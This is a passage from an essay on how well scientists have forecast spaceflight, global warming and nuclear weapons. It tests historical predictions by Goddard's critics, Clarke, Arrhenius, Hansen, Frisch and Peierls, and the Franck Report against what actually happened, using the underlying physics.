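*A Severe Stain on Credulity*, a New York Times editorial from January 1920, mocked Goddard's idea of sending a rocket to the Moon. It accepted that the rocket could reach the top of the atmosphere, but claimed that explosions beyond it would not make the rocket go faster, because it would have only a vacuum to push against. The editorial said Goddard seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools".

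This is wrong, because a rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and the derivation of the equation doesn't involve air. The writer also accused Jules Verne of a scientific slip for letting his travellers escape from an orbit around the Moon by firing rockets. The Apollo astronauts later started for home the same way. According to Motherboard, the newspaper printed a light-hearted retraction on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

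The chemist A. W. Bickerton made a better argument in 1926. A gram of anything needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth, but a gram of nitroglycerine releases fewer than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive couldn't escape the Earth even if it carried nothing. The argument was popular. In 1935 a New Zealand newspaper column, *Random Notes*, gave the same 15,000-calorie figure and reported that experts knew of no suitable propellant.

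Bickerton's numbers were right, but the propellant doesn't have to escape. A rocket leaves nearly all of it behind and transfers much of its energy to the small part that continues. Tsiolkovsky had already calculated that when the propellant weighs six times as much as the rest of the rocket, the rocket keeps 63% of the energy. Six grams of hydrogen and oxygen release about 23,000 calories, so the remaining gram would get about 14,500, nearly all it needs to escape. Even a fuel with no more energy than nitroglycerine could in principle bring a rocket to escape velocity, with an exhaust speed of up to 3.5 km/s and a mass ratio of about 24 before losses.

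In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell used the right theory but reached the absurd conclusion that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. His algebra was sound, but he assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so gentle that the rocket would burn most of its fuel holding itself up.

A formula in *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* (Clarke, 1945), by the British writer Arthur C. Clarke, makes it easy to see how much this matters. If a mission needs a mass ratio *R* without gravity, a rocket climbing straight up with acceleration *a* needs

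ratio with gravity = *R*^((*a* + *g*)/*a*)

where *g* is the acceleration of a falling object at the Earth's surface. Clarke took *R* as about 20 and *a* as 5*g*, which gives 37. If *a* is only equal to *g*, the ratio is about 400, and at half of *g* it is about 8,000. A modest mistake about how someone would fly the rocket therefore becomes an enormous mistake about its size. The Saturn V rockets that sent people to the Moon weighed about 3,000 tonnes and brought home a capsule of about 5, a ratio of roughly 600 to 1. Campbell's was about two billion to 1.

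### Failures of nerve and imagination

Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), divided such mistaken forecasts into two groups. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply. His examples include the scientists who laughed at space travel after Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and Hermann Oberth had already worked out its principles. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for important ones that nobody has discovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte declared in 1835 that people could never know what the stars are made of, and within half a century of his death astronomers were finding out with the spectroscope. Wells's frozen Earth was also a failure of imagination.

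Clarke thought that a failure of nerve was a kind of cowardice, but he had a personal stake in the matter. Air & Space Magazine's *H.M.S. Moon Rocket* describes how he and other members of the British Interplanetary Society designed their own Moon mission in the 1930s, so he had been one of the people the scientists were laughing at. His diagnosis doesn't fit the three sceptics very well. The editorial writer misunderstood a law of motion, Bickerton misapplied the conservation of energy, and Campbell started from bad assumptions. Checking their work against the published calculations would have helped all three, whereas more courage would not. Tsiolkovsky's calculations were hard to find, since few people outside Russia knew his work and translations came much later, but Goddard's and Oberth's were available to anyone who looked.

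Clarke's First Law says that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Bickerton, who was in his eighties, fits the law well. But the law is a poor guide to forecasts about limits, because a real limit, such as the one on a heat engine's efficiency, holds regardless of the age of the physicist who states it. Bickerton was wrong because, like the europium forecaster, he mistook a limit on one method for a limit on the goal.

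Clarke agreed with Popper that nobody can anticipate scientific breakthroughs, and went further, claiming that "the real future is not logically foreseeable". Spaceflight is a strong counterexample, because Tsiolkovsky foresaw it by logic from laws that were already more than two hundred years old.

### Clarke's radio stations

Clarke's own best-known forecast was partly right. *Extra-Terrestrial Relays* proposed sending radio and television around the world by way of stations in space. The farther a satellite is from the Earth, the longer it takes to go round, according to

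radius³ = *GMT*² / 4π²

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Earth and *T* the time for one orbit. If *T* is one day, the radius is about 42,000 km. A satellite at that distance above the equator turns with the Earth, so from the ground it seems to hang still in the sky and an aerial can point at it permanently. Clarke calculated that three of them could cover the globe, and that each would need only about 1.2 kilowatts to broadcast to the whole hemisphere below. London's television service had used about 3 kilowatts to reach an area less than fifty miles in radius.

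History of Information notes that Herman Potočnik had already described the geostationary orbit in a 1929 book that Clarke cited. Clarke's contribution was to predict, correctly, that satellites there could relay communications. He later recalled that an American satellite relayed a Christmas message from President Eisenhower in December 1958, and in 1964 Syncom 3 became the first satellite to stay above one spot on the equator.

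Syncom 3 carried no crew, whereas Clarke had imagined stations with living quarters and laboratories, their crews supplied by a regular rocket service. For power he preferred mirrors and a steam engine, although he mentioned that photoelectric devices might one day do the job more directly, as they now do. The crews are an odd mistake, because in the same paper he expected radio-controlled rockets to stay in orbit and broadcast scientific data. He may have suffered a failure of imagination himself, by assuming that somebody would have to look after the equipment. Electronics in 1945 depended on glass valves that burned out, and the transistor came two years later.

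He also expected atomic rockets within twenty years, with exhaust speeds about a thousand times higher than before. Physicists had just shown that the energy was there, but nobody had a design for an engine that could turn it into such an exhaust, and nobody has built one since. His forecast of the relays rested on calculations that any engineer could check. (It is only one paper, and Clarke's record over all his forecasts is a separate matter.)

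### The parts that physics could not supply

Knowing the rocket equation did little to help people predict when spaceflight would arrive. Goddard flew the first liquid-fuel rocket on 16 March 1926, and it travelled 184 feet in two and a half seconds. In 1945, Clarke reported that German engineers thought a space station might be possible in fifty to a hundred years. Working from the same physics, he believed rockets that could reach orbit were "only a matter of years" away. He was right about the rockets, since the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957.

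The rocket equation also can't be used to predict who will pay for spaceflight. In *Rockets in Planetary Space* (1923), Oberth claimed that people could use the technology of the day to build machines that would leave the atmosphere, and could travel in them safely. He added that such machines might become profitable within a few decades under certain economic conditions. But governments that wanted weapons paid for the first big rockets, first Germany with the V-2 and then the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. The rivalry between those two countries then turned a trip to the Moon into a national project with a deadline. Without it, the first landing could easily have come decades later, or might still not have happened.

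Cost estimates were also poor. Time magazine reported, at some point between the first atomic bomb and the first satellite, that enthusiasts thought they could get to the Moon for $4 billion. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, which is several times as much even after allowing for inflation. Engineers can use the mass ratio to calculate how much propellant a rocket needs, but propellant is a small part of the total cost.

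Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. Then the landings stopped, which few of the people who had forecast spaceflight expected. In September 1969, a task group advising President Nixon drew up plans that included a base on the Moon by around 1980. In 1974, the physicist Gerard O'Neill suggested that a colony of 10,000 people could be living in space as early as 1988. These were forecasts of what a determined country could do, and their dates depended on the country staying determined. But the United States had already beaten the Soviet Union to the Moon, and its government had little reason to keep paying.

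Physics explains part of why a base is so much harder than a visit. Pettit thinks people will never have thriving outposts on other worlds if they have to bring everything from Earth, so he recommends making fuel and building materials on site. O'Neill planned to build his colony mostly from lunar material for the same reason. Nobody has tried either idea on a useful scale or shown that it is impossible.

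In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II mission, the first people to do so since Apollo (Lada, *When will NASA launch Artemis III*, 2026). They didn't land. NASA (2026) confirmed in a 23 October update that the next mission, Artemis III, will only test docking with two companies' landers in Earth orbit in 2027. A landing is due in 2028 on Artemis IV, though Geo News' *NASA Artemis III explained* (2026) reports that outside experts doubt the date. China is aiming for 2030. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but it orbits only a few hundred kilometres above Earth. According to MeriTalk's *NASA Targets Artemis III Launch Next Year* (2026), NASA hopes to have people on the Moon for the long term by the mid-2030s, more than fifty years after the date in Nixon's plans.

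## Global warming and the physics of carbon dioxide

Forecasts of global warming, like forecasts of spaceflight, combine physics with guesses about what people will do. Physicists can calculate roughly how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the Earth. Forecasters have to estimate separately how much people will release, because that depends on population, wealth, technology and politics.

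In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6 °C. "Carbonic acid" was then a common name for carbon dioxide. He mainly wanted to explain the ice ages.

### How Arrhenius reached his estimate

Sunlight passes fairly easily through the air and warms the ground, which gives off the heat as infrared radiation. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of this radiation on its way out. Arrhenius needed to know how strongly each gas absorbs it, but he couldn't afford the equipment to measure this, so he used the astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon. When the Moon is low in the sky, its rays cross more air, and therefore more carbon dioxide, than when it is high. By comparing measurements at different heights and humidities,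 Arrhenius could separate the effects of the two gases.

He then worked out a heat balance. Over time the Earth must lose as much heat as it gains, so if the air absorbs more of the outgoing radiation, the ground has to warm until the two match again. He calculated the new temperature for each ten-degree band of latitude and each season. Because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, he repeated each calculation with the extra vapour, assuming that relative humidity would stay the same. For doubled carbon dioxide, he got about 5 °C of warming near the equator and 6 °C at 60 to 70 degrees north.

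In his results, multiplying the carbon dioxide by 1.5 raised the temperature by about 3.4 °C, and multiplying it by roughly 1.5 again raised it by about the same amount. He warned that this rule held only over the range he had studied, and said that his figures for a doubling or more were extrapolations and probably a little too high.

### Three thousand years

Arrhenius's colleague Arvid Högbom calculated that burning the world's coal, about 500 million tons a year, added about a thousandth as much carbon dioxide each year as the air already held. *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), a history from the American Institute of Physics, reports that Arrhenius thought the level would take perhaps three thousand years to double at that rate. Högbom doubted that it ever would, partly because he expected seawater to absorb most of the extra gas. By 1908 people were burning much more coal,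 and Arrhenius suggested that warming might appear within a few centuries.

Högbom assumed that the air contained 300 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, so adding a thousandth of that each year meant a rise of 0.3 ppm a year. CBS News' *Greenhouse gas levels set records in 2025, U.N. says, expressing alarm* gives an average rise of 2.6 ppm a year over the past decade, even though the land and oceans take up about half of what people emit. If that rate continued, the level would reach twice its pre-industrial value in about 2075, some 180 years after Arrhenius's paper.

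Arrhenius's estimate of the warming was about twice today's best estimate, and his estimate of the time was more than fifteen times too long. The time estimate was conditional on people continuing to burn fuel at the 1896 rate. Neither he nor anyone else had a theory of how fast industry would grow.

### Why most scientists rejected the idea

In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström published an objection that looked decisive. His assistant had passed infrared radiation through a tube containing somewhat less carbon dioxide than it would meet on its way up through the atmosphere. Removing a third of the gas hardly changed how much radiation got through. Ångström concluded that the gas was already absorbing nearly all it could, so adding more would make almost no difference. Water vapour also seemed to block the same radiation. As late as 1951, a standard reference work for meteorologists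 reported that scientists had abandoned the carbon dioxide theory for this reason.

Ångström mistakenly treated the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube. Radiation passes up through many layers, each of which absorbs some and gives some off, and it escapes to space from the thin upper air. With more carbon dioxide, it escapes from higher up, where the air is colder and gives off less heat. The Earth then loses less heat than it receives, so it warms. Like Bickerton in his argument against rockets, Ångström drew a false conclusion from a sound figure because he misunderstood how the system worked. Arrhenius replied with a long paper on the upper layers, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it.

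Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, revived the theory in 1938. He estimated that carbon dioxide had risen by about 10% in a century and that a doubling would warm the Earth by 2 °C. His critics pointed out that he had ignored convection, in which rising air carries heat upwards, and couldn't say what clouds would do. Callendar was right that the gas would warm the Earth, but AIP thinks his critics "were reasoning well enough", because the physics was still too poorly known to settle the question and most of the warming up to 1940 was natural.

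### The estimate since 1967

In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published a computer model of a single column of air that included convection. When they kept the amount of water vapour fixed, doubling carbon dioxide warmed the surface by about 1.3 °C. When they kept relative humidity fixed, as Arrhenius had, the warming was a little over 2 °C.

In 1979 a panel of American scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney compared global climate models and estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would most likely warm the planet by about 3 °C, with a probable error of 1.5 °C either way. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also gave 3 °C as its best estimate in its 2021 report. It judged a range of 2.5 to 4 °C likely and 2 to 5 °C very likely.

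The best estimate therefore hasn't changed in more than forty years, although computers have become vastly more powerful. The range has narrowed only slowly, mainly because of clouds. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and a small difference in how many disappear as the world warms makes a large difference to the result.

### From carbon dioxide to degrees

A standard approximation for the extra heating is

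added heating = 5.35 × ln(*C* / *C*₀)

where *C*₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide and *C* the later one. The answer is in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and climate scientists call it a "forcing". The logarithm expresses Arrhenius's rule that equal multiplications of the gas give equal steps in temperature.

Doubling carbon dioxide adds 5.35 × ln 2, or 3.7 watts per square metre, of heating, which is about 1.5% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so the Earth can radiate 1.5% more by warming only about 0.4%. Seen from space, it radiates like a body at about 255 kelvin, and 0.4% of that is 1 °C. The rest of the best estimate of 3 °C comes from feedbacks, changes caused by the warming itself, such as more water vapour, less snow and ice, and different clouds, which are harder to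 calculate than the basic radiation physics.

To turn any forcing into a temperature, one multiplies:

temperature rise = warming per doubling × added heating / 3.7

The figure of 3 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide applies once the oceans have finished warming in response, which takes centuries. The IPCC's best estimate of the warming when carbon dioxide reaches double its starting level and is still rising is 1.8 °C.

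The World Meteorological Organization's *Carbon dioxide levels increase by record amount to new highs in 2024* gives a concentration of 377.1 ppm in 2004. By 2025 it was 426.8 ppm. The added heating is 5.35 × ln(426.8/377.1), or 0.66 watts per square metre, so the expected warming is 1.8 × 0.66/3.7, or about 0.3 °C. The same calculation also works from the pre-industrial level, which the Met Office's *Rising greenhouse gas concentrations lead to ice loss and drying soils* gives as about 278 ppm.

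| Starting level | Added heating by 2025 | Warming by 2025 | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 377.1 ppm (2004) | 0.66 watts per square metre | 0.3 °C | 0.5 °C |
| 278 ppm (pre-industrial) | 2.29 watts per square metre | 1.1 °C | 1.9 °C |

Measured warming exceeds 1.1 °C. WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) reports that 2025 was 1.43 ± 0.13 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average.

The simple sum leaves out methane, nitrous oxide and other greenhouse gases. Carbon dioxide accounts for about 66% of the warming effect, so including the others would raise the heating to about 3.5 watts and the expected warming to 1.7 °C, which is more than has been observed. Aerosols, the fine particles in smoke and industrial haze, cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and making clouds brighter, and they probably account for most of the difference. The sum also leaves out volcanoes, changes in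 the Sun and natural swings from year to year, so it shows only that the theory gives roughly the right amount of warming.

### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) provides a better test. It compares projections published between 1970 and 2007 with what happened afterwards. The main comparison excludes the 2007 projection because ten years was too short to judge it. That leaves 17 projections, 14 from eleven early papers and three from IPCC reports.

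Ten of the 17 matched the observed warming within the uncertainties. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

But a model with perfect physics will give the wrong temperature if someone feeds it the wrong emissions. The researchers didn't rerun the old models with the real figures. They divided each projection's warming by its added heating, did the same for the real world, and compared the two:

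implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × temperature change / change in heating

On this measure, 14 of the 17 matched.

The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because the projections' average skill score didn't change. Hausfather and colleagues scored each projection on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming that the temperature won't change, and the average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The correction raised some scores and lowered others. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, but they also left out every gas except carbon dioxide, which made their heating too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, so their temperatures came out about right, partly by luck.

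The correction also depends on knowing how much heating occurred. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that this is still uncertain, mostly because of aerosols. With this uncertainty, more models can count as consistent with the real heating.

Even so, all 17 projections beat the baseline of no change by their central scores. In the early 1970s, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would not have led a forecaster to predict warming. The modellers expected it because of the physics of carbon dioxide.

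### Hansen's three scenarios

The most disputed of the 17 came from the NASA scientist James Hansen, who presented them to the United States Senate in 1988. He and his colleagues ran one model with three assumptions about future emissions. In Scenario A emissions grew very fast, in Scenario B they grew more moderately, and in Scenario C people cut them drastically. Hansen's team called B "perhaps the most plausible".

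Scenario B projected about 54% more warming than occurred by 2017, and critics have often cited this as a failure of climate science. The heating in the scenario grew 27% faster than in reality, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Their figures for carbon dioxide were close. Governments had agreed in 1987 to limit the most important halocarbons to protect the ozone layer, and nobody could have worked out that treaty's effects from atmospheric physics.

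If warming is proportional to heating, the wrong inputs multiplied the projected warming by roughly 1.27. The total error was a factor of 1.54, so even with the right inputs, the model would have projected about 21% too much warming (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21). Part of that excess arises because the models report air temperature everywhere, whereas the observations use water temperature at sea, which has risen more slowly. Hansen's model was also rather sensitive, with about 4.2 °C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. The remaining error is within the uncertainties, so Hausfather and colleagues class Scenario B as consistent with observations once they allow for the inputs.

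The 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider was a failure of theory. Their model responded far too weakly to carbon dioxide, so it projected too little warming and would have done so with any realistic emissions.

Scenario C shows why it is risky to judge a forecast by its result alone. It had the best temperature score of Hansen's three scenarios, at 0.66, against 0.48 for B and 0.38 for A, but it assumed emissions cuts that nobody made. The model was too sensitive, but the inputs were so low that the scenario still projected too little warming.

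Modellers now publish several emissions scenarios and calculate the warming for each. These forecasts are conditional, because physics can't show which scenario will come true. That depends on things like the price of solar power, which is also hard to forecast.

### The records since 2023

The years 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest on record, and the jump in 2023 was larger than most climate scientists had expected. Part of the jump came from El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and releases heat into the air. In *Science*, Helge Goessling and colleagues traced much of the rest to a decline in low cloud, which let in more sunlight.

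Cleaner fuel for ships and cleaner industry in China may have caused the decline by removing aerosols that had been brightening the clouds, in which case modellers had an input wrong. But if the clouds thinned because the world was warming, the feedback may be stronger than most models assume, and that would be an error in the theory. Chance may also have played a part, and researchers haven't settled how much each contributed.

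In 2025, Jens Terhaar and colleagues asked in *Nature* whether climate models can produce such a jump. From April 2023 to March 2024, the sea surface was on average 0.25 °C warmer than in the previous record period. Terhaar's team estimated that a jump of this size should happen about once in 512 years at the present rate of warming, and would be practically impossible without the warming trend. They found similar jumps among 270 model simulations, after which temperatures returned to the trend. So the event was possible in the models, but they didn't predict when it would come, and can't be expected to, because weather is chaotic like the planets' orbits. Still, when such a rare event happens, it is reasonable to wonder whether the estimated odds were right.

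Temperatures fell slightly in 2025, as those simulations suggested they would. Then another El Niño developed, which Rohde (2026) described in *October 2026 Temperature Update* as at record strength. The Straits Times' *Global warming hits new monthly high as November tops 2 deg C* reports that November 2026 was 2.05 °C above the pre-industrial average, according to preliminary data. The previous monthly record was 1.78 °C. Zeke Hausfather, who led the study of past projections, said he was "legitimately surprised and worried" to see such a month this early.

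Even in November, forecasters disagreed about whether 2026 would be the warmest year on record. On 3 November Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, gave it a 67% chance of passing 2024. Later that month, Rohde thought a record almost certain, while the European Union's monitoring service expected 2026 to rank second, according to The New Indian Express' *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (2026). The year's rank is a weak test of the theory, and a better one will be whether temperatures return to the projected trend once this El Niño has passed. WMO, in *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase* (2026), expects El Niño's heat to last well into 2027.

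### Regions and tipping points

The global average temperature is the easiest part of the climate to predict, because it depends mainly on the balance between heat coming in and heat going out. Some broad patterns are also predictable. Arrhenius expected more warming over land than over the sea, and thought melting snow would shift the strongest warming towards the poles. Measurements have since confirmed both patterns.

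Forecasts for individual regions are much less reliable, because they depend on where winds and currents carry heat and moisture. A slight shift in a storm track can make one country wetter and its neighbour drier while barely changing the global average. Models that predict similar global warming can therefore differ on whether a place will get more rain or less.

Tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a change continues without further warming, are even harder to predict. An ice sheet may pass one when its surface melts and sinks into warmer air, which makes it melt faster. Physicists understand this mechanism, but the threshold depends on details of the ice and the ground beneath it that are difficult to measure. In 2022 David Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that the Greenland ice sheet would start to collapse at between 0.8 and 3 °C of global warming. For the Atlantic current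 that carries heat northwards, their range was 1.4 to 8 °C. The world has already passed the lower end of the first range and is at about the lower end of the second. The upper end of the second range is more warming than Arrhenius expected from doubling the carbon dioxide.

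## Nuclear weapons and the arms race

By 1904, physicists knew that atoms hold an enormous store of energy. Radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings without any visible fuel. Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on radioactivity, wrote in a textbook that a small quantity of matter would yield a huge amount of energy if anyone could control how fast radioactive elements break down. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) traces the next 35 years of debate. Hardly anyone disputed that the energy was there, but people disagreed about whether anyone could release it on demand and, later, about what governments would do with it.

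Rutherford's former colleague Frederick Soddy, a chemist, was one of the first to warn the public. In 1903 he called the Earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that might only need a suitable detonator. H. G. Wells used Soddy's work on radium in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which scientists learn to speed up radioactive decay and aircraft drop "atomic bombs" on cities in a war in the 1950s. One passage, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, compares the effect to the crater of a small volcano. Wells correctly predicted that atomic energy could destroy cities, but he wrongly had the bombs erupt for weeks because he modelled them on radium, which releases its energy gradually.

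Rutherford discussed the novel with a reporter that August, for the New Zealand Herald's *Radio Activity*. He considered Wells's idea a dream of the future, because nobody had found a way to change the rate of decay, and even extreme heat and cold made no difference. He was right about radium, whose decay physicists still can't speed up to any useful degree, but the energy eventually came from a different process.

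### Rutherford's moonshine and Szilard's chain reaction

In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei at Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge by firing protons at them. Newspapers predicted boundless energy. In September 1933, Rutherford told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that such talk was "moonshine".

His objection was that the process wasted nearly all the energy put into it. Each split nucleus released about 17 million electron volts (a unit suited to single atoms), but by a figure he gave later, only about one proton in 100 million succeeded in splitting one. If each proton carries a million electron volts, then

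energy supplied / energy released = (100 million × 1 million) / 17 million ≈ 6 million

Whether Rutherford made a bad forecast depends on which version of his words one reads. In the version that Badash and colleagues quote, he was talking only about "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", and he was right. The Times report, which Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reprints, has him dismissing anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms. In New Zealand, the Evening Star's *Marsh of Science* (1933) reported that experiments had "proved" such hopes to be moonshine, and by then a remark about the machines of 1933 had become a false limit forecast.

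Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a summary of the speech. While crossing a street soon afterwards, he thought of a way round the problem. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, also in Rutherford's laboratory. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it as it repels a proton. Szilard realised that if some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, each of those could set off another reaction. The number of reactions would double at every step:

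reactions at step *n* = 2^*n*

After 80 doublings, that is about a million billion billion. Nobody has to supply the energy for each shot, so the factor of six million no longer matters.

Rutherford and Szilard both knew about the neutron, but Rutherford doesn't seem to have thought of a chain reaction. Szilard had, though he didn't know which element, if any, would sustain one. He patented the idea in 1934 and kept it secret. Badash and colleagues conclude that only Szilard seriously considered a chain reaction, but their own evidence suggests he wasn't quite the only one. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau made an excellent conditional forecast when he said that if anyone found a reaction that is started by neutrons and releases more of them, "one is all set".

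The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately foresaw a terrible weapon and disparaged atomic energy to delay it. There is some evidence for this. In 1916 Rutherford said he hoped nobody would release the energy until people had learned to live in peace, and around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. But he also assured a friend in a private letter that atomic disintegration would have happened long ago if it were feasible, and that he slept soundly. He wrote that letter before the neutron was discovered, so it doesn't settle what he thought in 1933. By 1936 he was saying openly that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, which would be odd if he was trying to hide them.

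Other eminent physicists were more pessimistic. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of using the energy seemed. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, thought that humans were powerless to do "any titanic physical damage" because the heavy elements that could release energy by breaking apart make up less than 1% of all matter. But 1% of all matter is still a large amount, and he ignored the energy available from joining light nuclei.

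In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, a process they called fission. Physicists could already have seen from measured atomic masses that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy, yet Badash and colleagues found no sign that anyone had discussed it. As with the ban on copying quantum states, people had the theory for years before they noticed one of its consequences. Few guessed the timing either. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected nuclear energy to arrive after travel to the Moon, but the bomb came 24 years before the first landing.

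### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Within months of the discovery, experiments showed that fission also releases neutrons, so Szilard's condition was met. But a bomb still looked impractical, because only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the light form that splits most readily. Most physicists were thinking of natural uranium and concluded that any bomb would be far too heavy to carry.

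Frisch was by then a refugee in Birmingham, where he and another refugee, Rudolf Peierls, estimated that a bomb would need about a pound of separated uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940) set out the implications in a secret paper for the British government, the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. This was exploratory engineering, because nobody had built such a bomb or separated more than a trace of the material.

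| What Frisch and Peierls expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| An explosion equal to 1,000 tons of dynamite | About 15,000 tons at Hiroshima |
| Destruction of the centre of a big city | Correct |
| Deadly radiation for days, spreading downwind | Correct for explosions near the ground, much less so for those high in the air |
| No effective shelter for large numbers of people | Still broadly true close to the explosion |
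| A counter-threat as the best reply | The basis of nuclear strategy since 1949 |
| About a pound of material | Dozens of times more |
| A separation plant small enough to escape notice | Some of the largest buildings in the world |
| Several months to separate enough material | About three years for the whole effort |

Earlier predictions were too pessimistic about radiation at Hiroshima. Because the bomb exploded high above the city, little radioactive material settled there, and rescuers could enter the same day, although some later fell ill. In 1954, however, fallout from an American test at ground level in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat about 130 km away.

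They were very wrong about the quantity but right about the consequences, because the quantity mattered much less than the energy in each nucleus. One fission releases about 200 million electron volts, whereas even a very energetic chemical reaction releases only a few. With a difference of tens of millions to one, a bomb that needs dozens of times more material than expected can still fit in an aircraft and destroy a city centre. Needing more material also doesn't make the explosion weaker, and they underestimated the explosion too.

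Frisch and Peierls's conclusions about shelter and deterrence needed only one premise, that a single aircraft could destroy the middle of a city. If no shelter would protect many people, a government could not rely on defence, and its remaining option was to threaten an attacker with the same weapon. Frisch and Peierls said they weren't competent to judge the bomb's strategic value, but these conclusions required very little knowledge of strategy. The argument would have failed only if the bomb had needed thousands of times more uranium, making it too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

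The error did ruin Frisch and Peierls's forecasts about industry. A modest plant might have separated a pound of uranium-235, but separating dozens of times as much took a vast programme. They had called the critical quantity the only uncertainty and warned that a larger figure would make the bomb harder to build.

Frisch and Peierls predicted people's decisions less well than they predicted the physics. In 1940 they thought Britain might not want to use a weapon that would kill so many civilians, but in 1945 the United States, with British consent, used it on two cities. They also feared that Germany was already building a bomb, because all the relevant theory had been published. The theory did give reason to think Germany might try, but the German programme never came close to producing a bomb.

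### The Franck Report

By June 1945, Germany had surrendered and the Americans were about to test a bomb. At the University of Chicago, where work on the bomb had slowed, the Nobel laureate James Franck formed a committee to consider what would come next. Its members included Szilard, who had been one of the first to call for a bomb but had become worried about its use on Japan (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

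In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) predicted that without an effective international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level.

They reached this conclusion by examining how the United States might hope to stay safe. Secrecy wouldn't work for more than a few years, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps. The United States and its allies couldn't monopolize the uranium either. The Soviet Union covered about a fifth of the Earth's land and very probably had some of its own, and the old Czech mines were also outside Western control. American industry could produce more and better bombs than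 any other country's, but they would not protect American cities from a surprise attack.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected the Soviets to take about fifteen or twenty years. He knew far more than the Chicago scientists about how hard the engineering was. But he had also been buying up the world's known high-grade uranium, and he believed that the Soviet Union had very little. The Franck Report had warned against counting on such a shortage.

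The committee was also partly lucky. Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on detailed information about the American bomb, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet program a year or two. The report discusses how knowledge would spread as scientists returned to their universities, but it doesn't mention spies. Without them, the Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, later than the committee's estimate but far closer to it than to Groves's.

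The Franck Report's other political forecasts were less accurate. If drawing level means having as many warheads as the United States, the Soviet Union took until the late 1970s. Franck and his colleagues thought an arms race would probably lead to war because the attacker would have a large advantage. They argued that a country could protect itself only by scattering its industry and the people of its big cities. No such war has happened, and no country has dispersed its cities. Frisch and Peierls came closer with their single remark about a counter-threat. One reason is that engineers later put missiles on submarines, which an attacker can't reliably destroy first. Franck's committee had assumed that the victim would have to retaliate with aircraft.

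Franck and colleagues also recommended showing the bomb to the world, in the desert or on a barren island, before anyone used it in war. A panel of scientists advising the government doubted that a demonstration would make Japan surrender. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, the committee in charge decided on 21 June to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. So nobody knows whether a demonstration would have prevented the arms race, but the Soviet programme had already started in 1943, which is a reason to doubt that it would have.

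### Kennedy's warning

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He added that a president in the 1970s might have to face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

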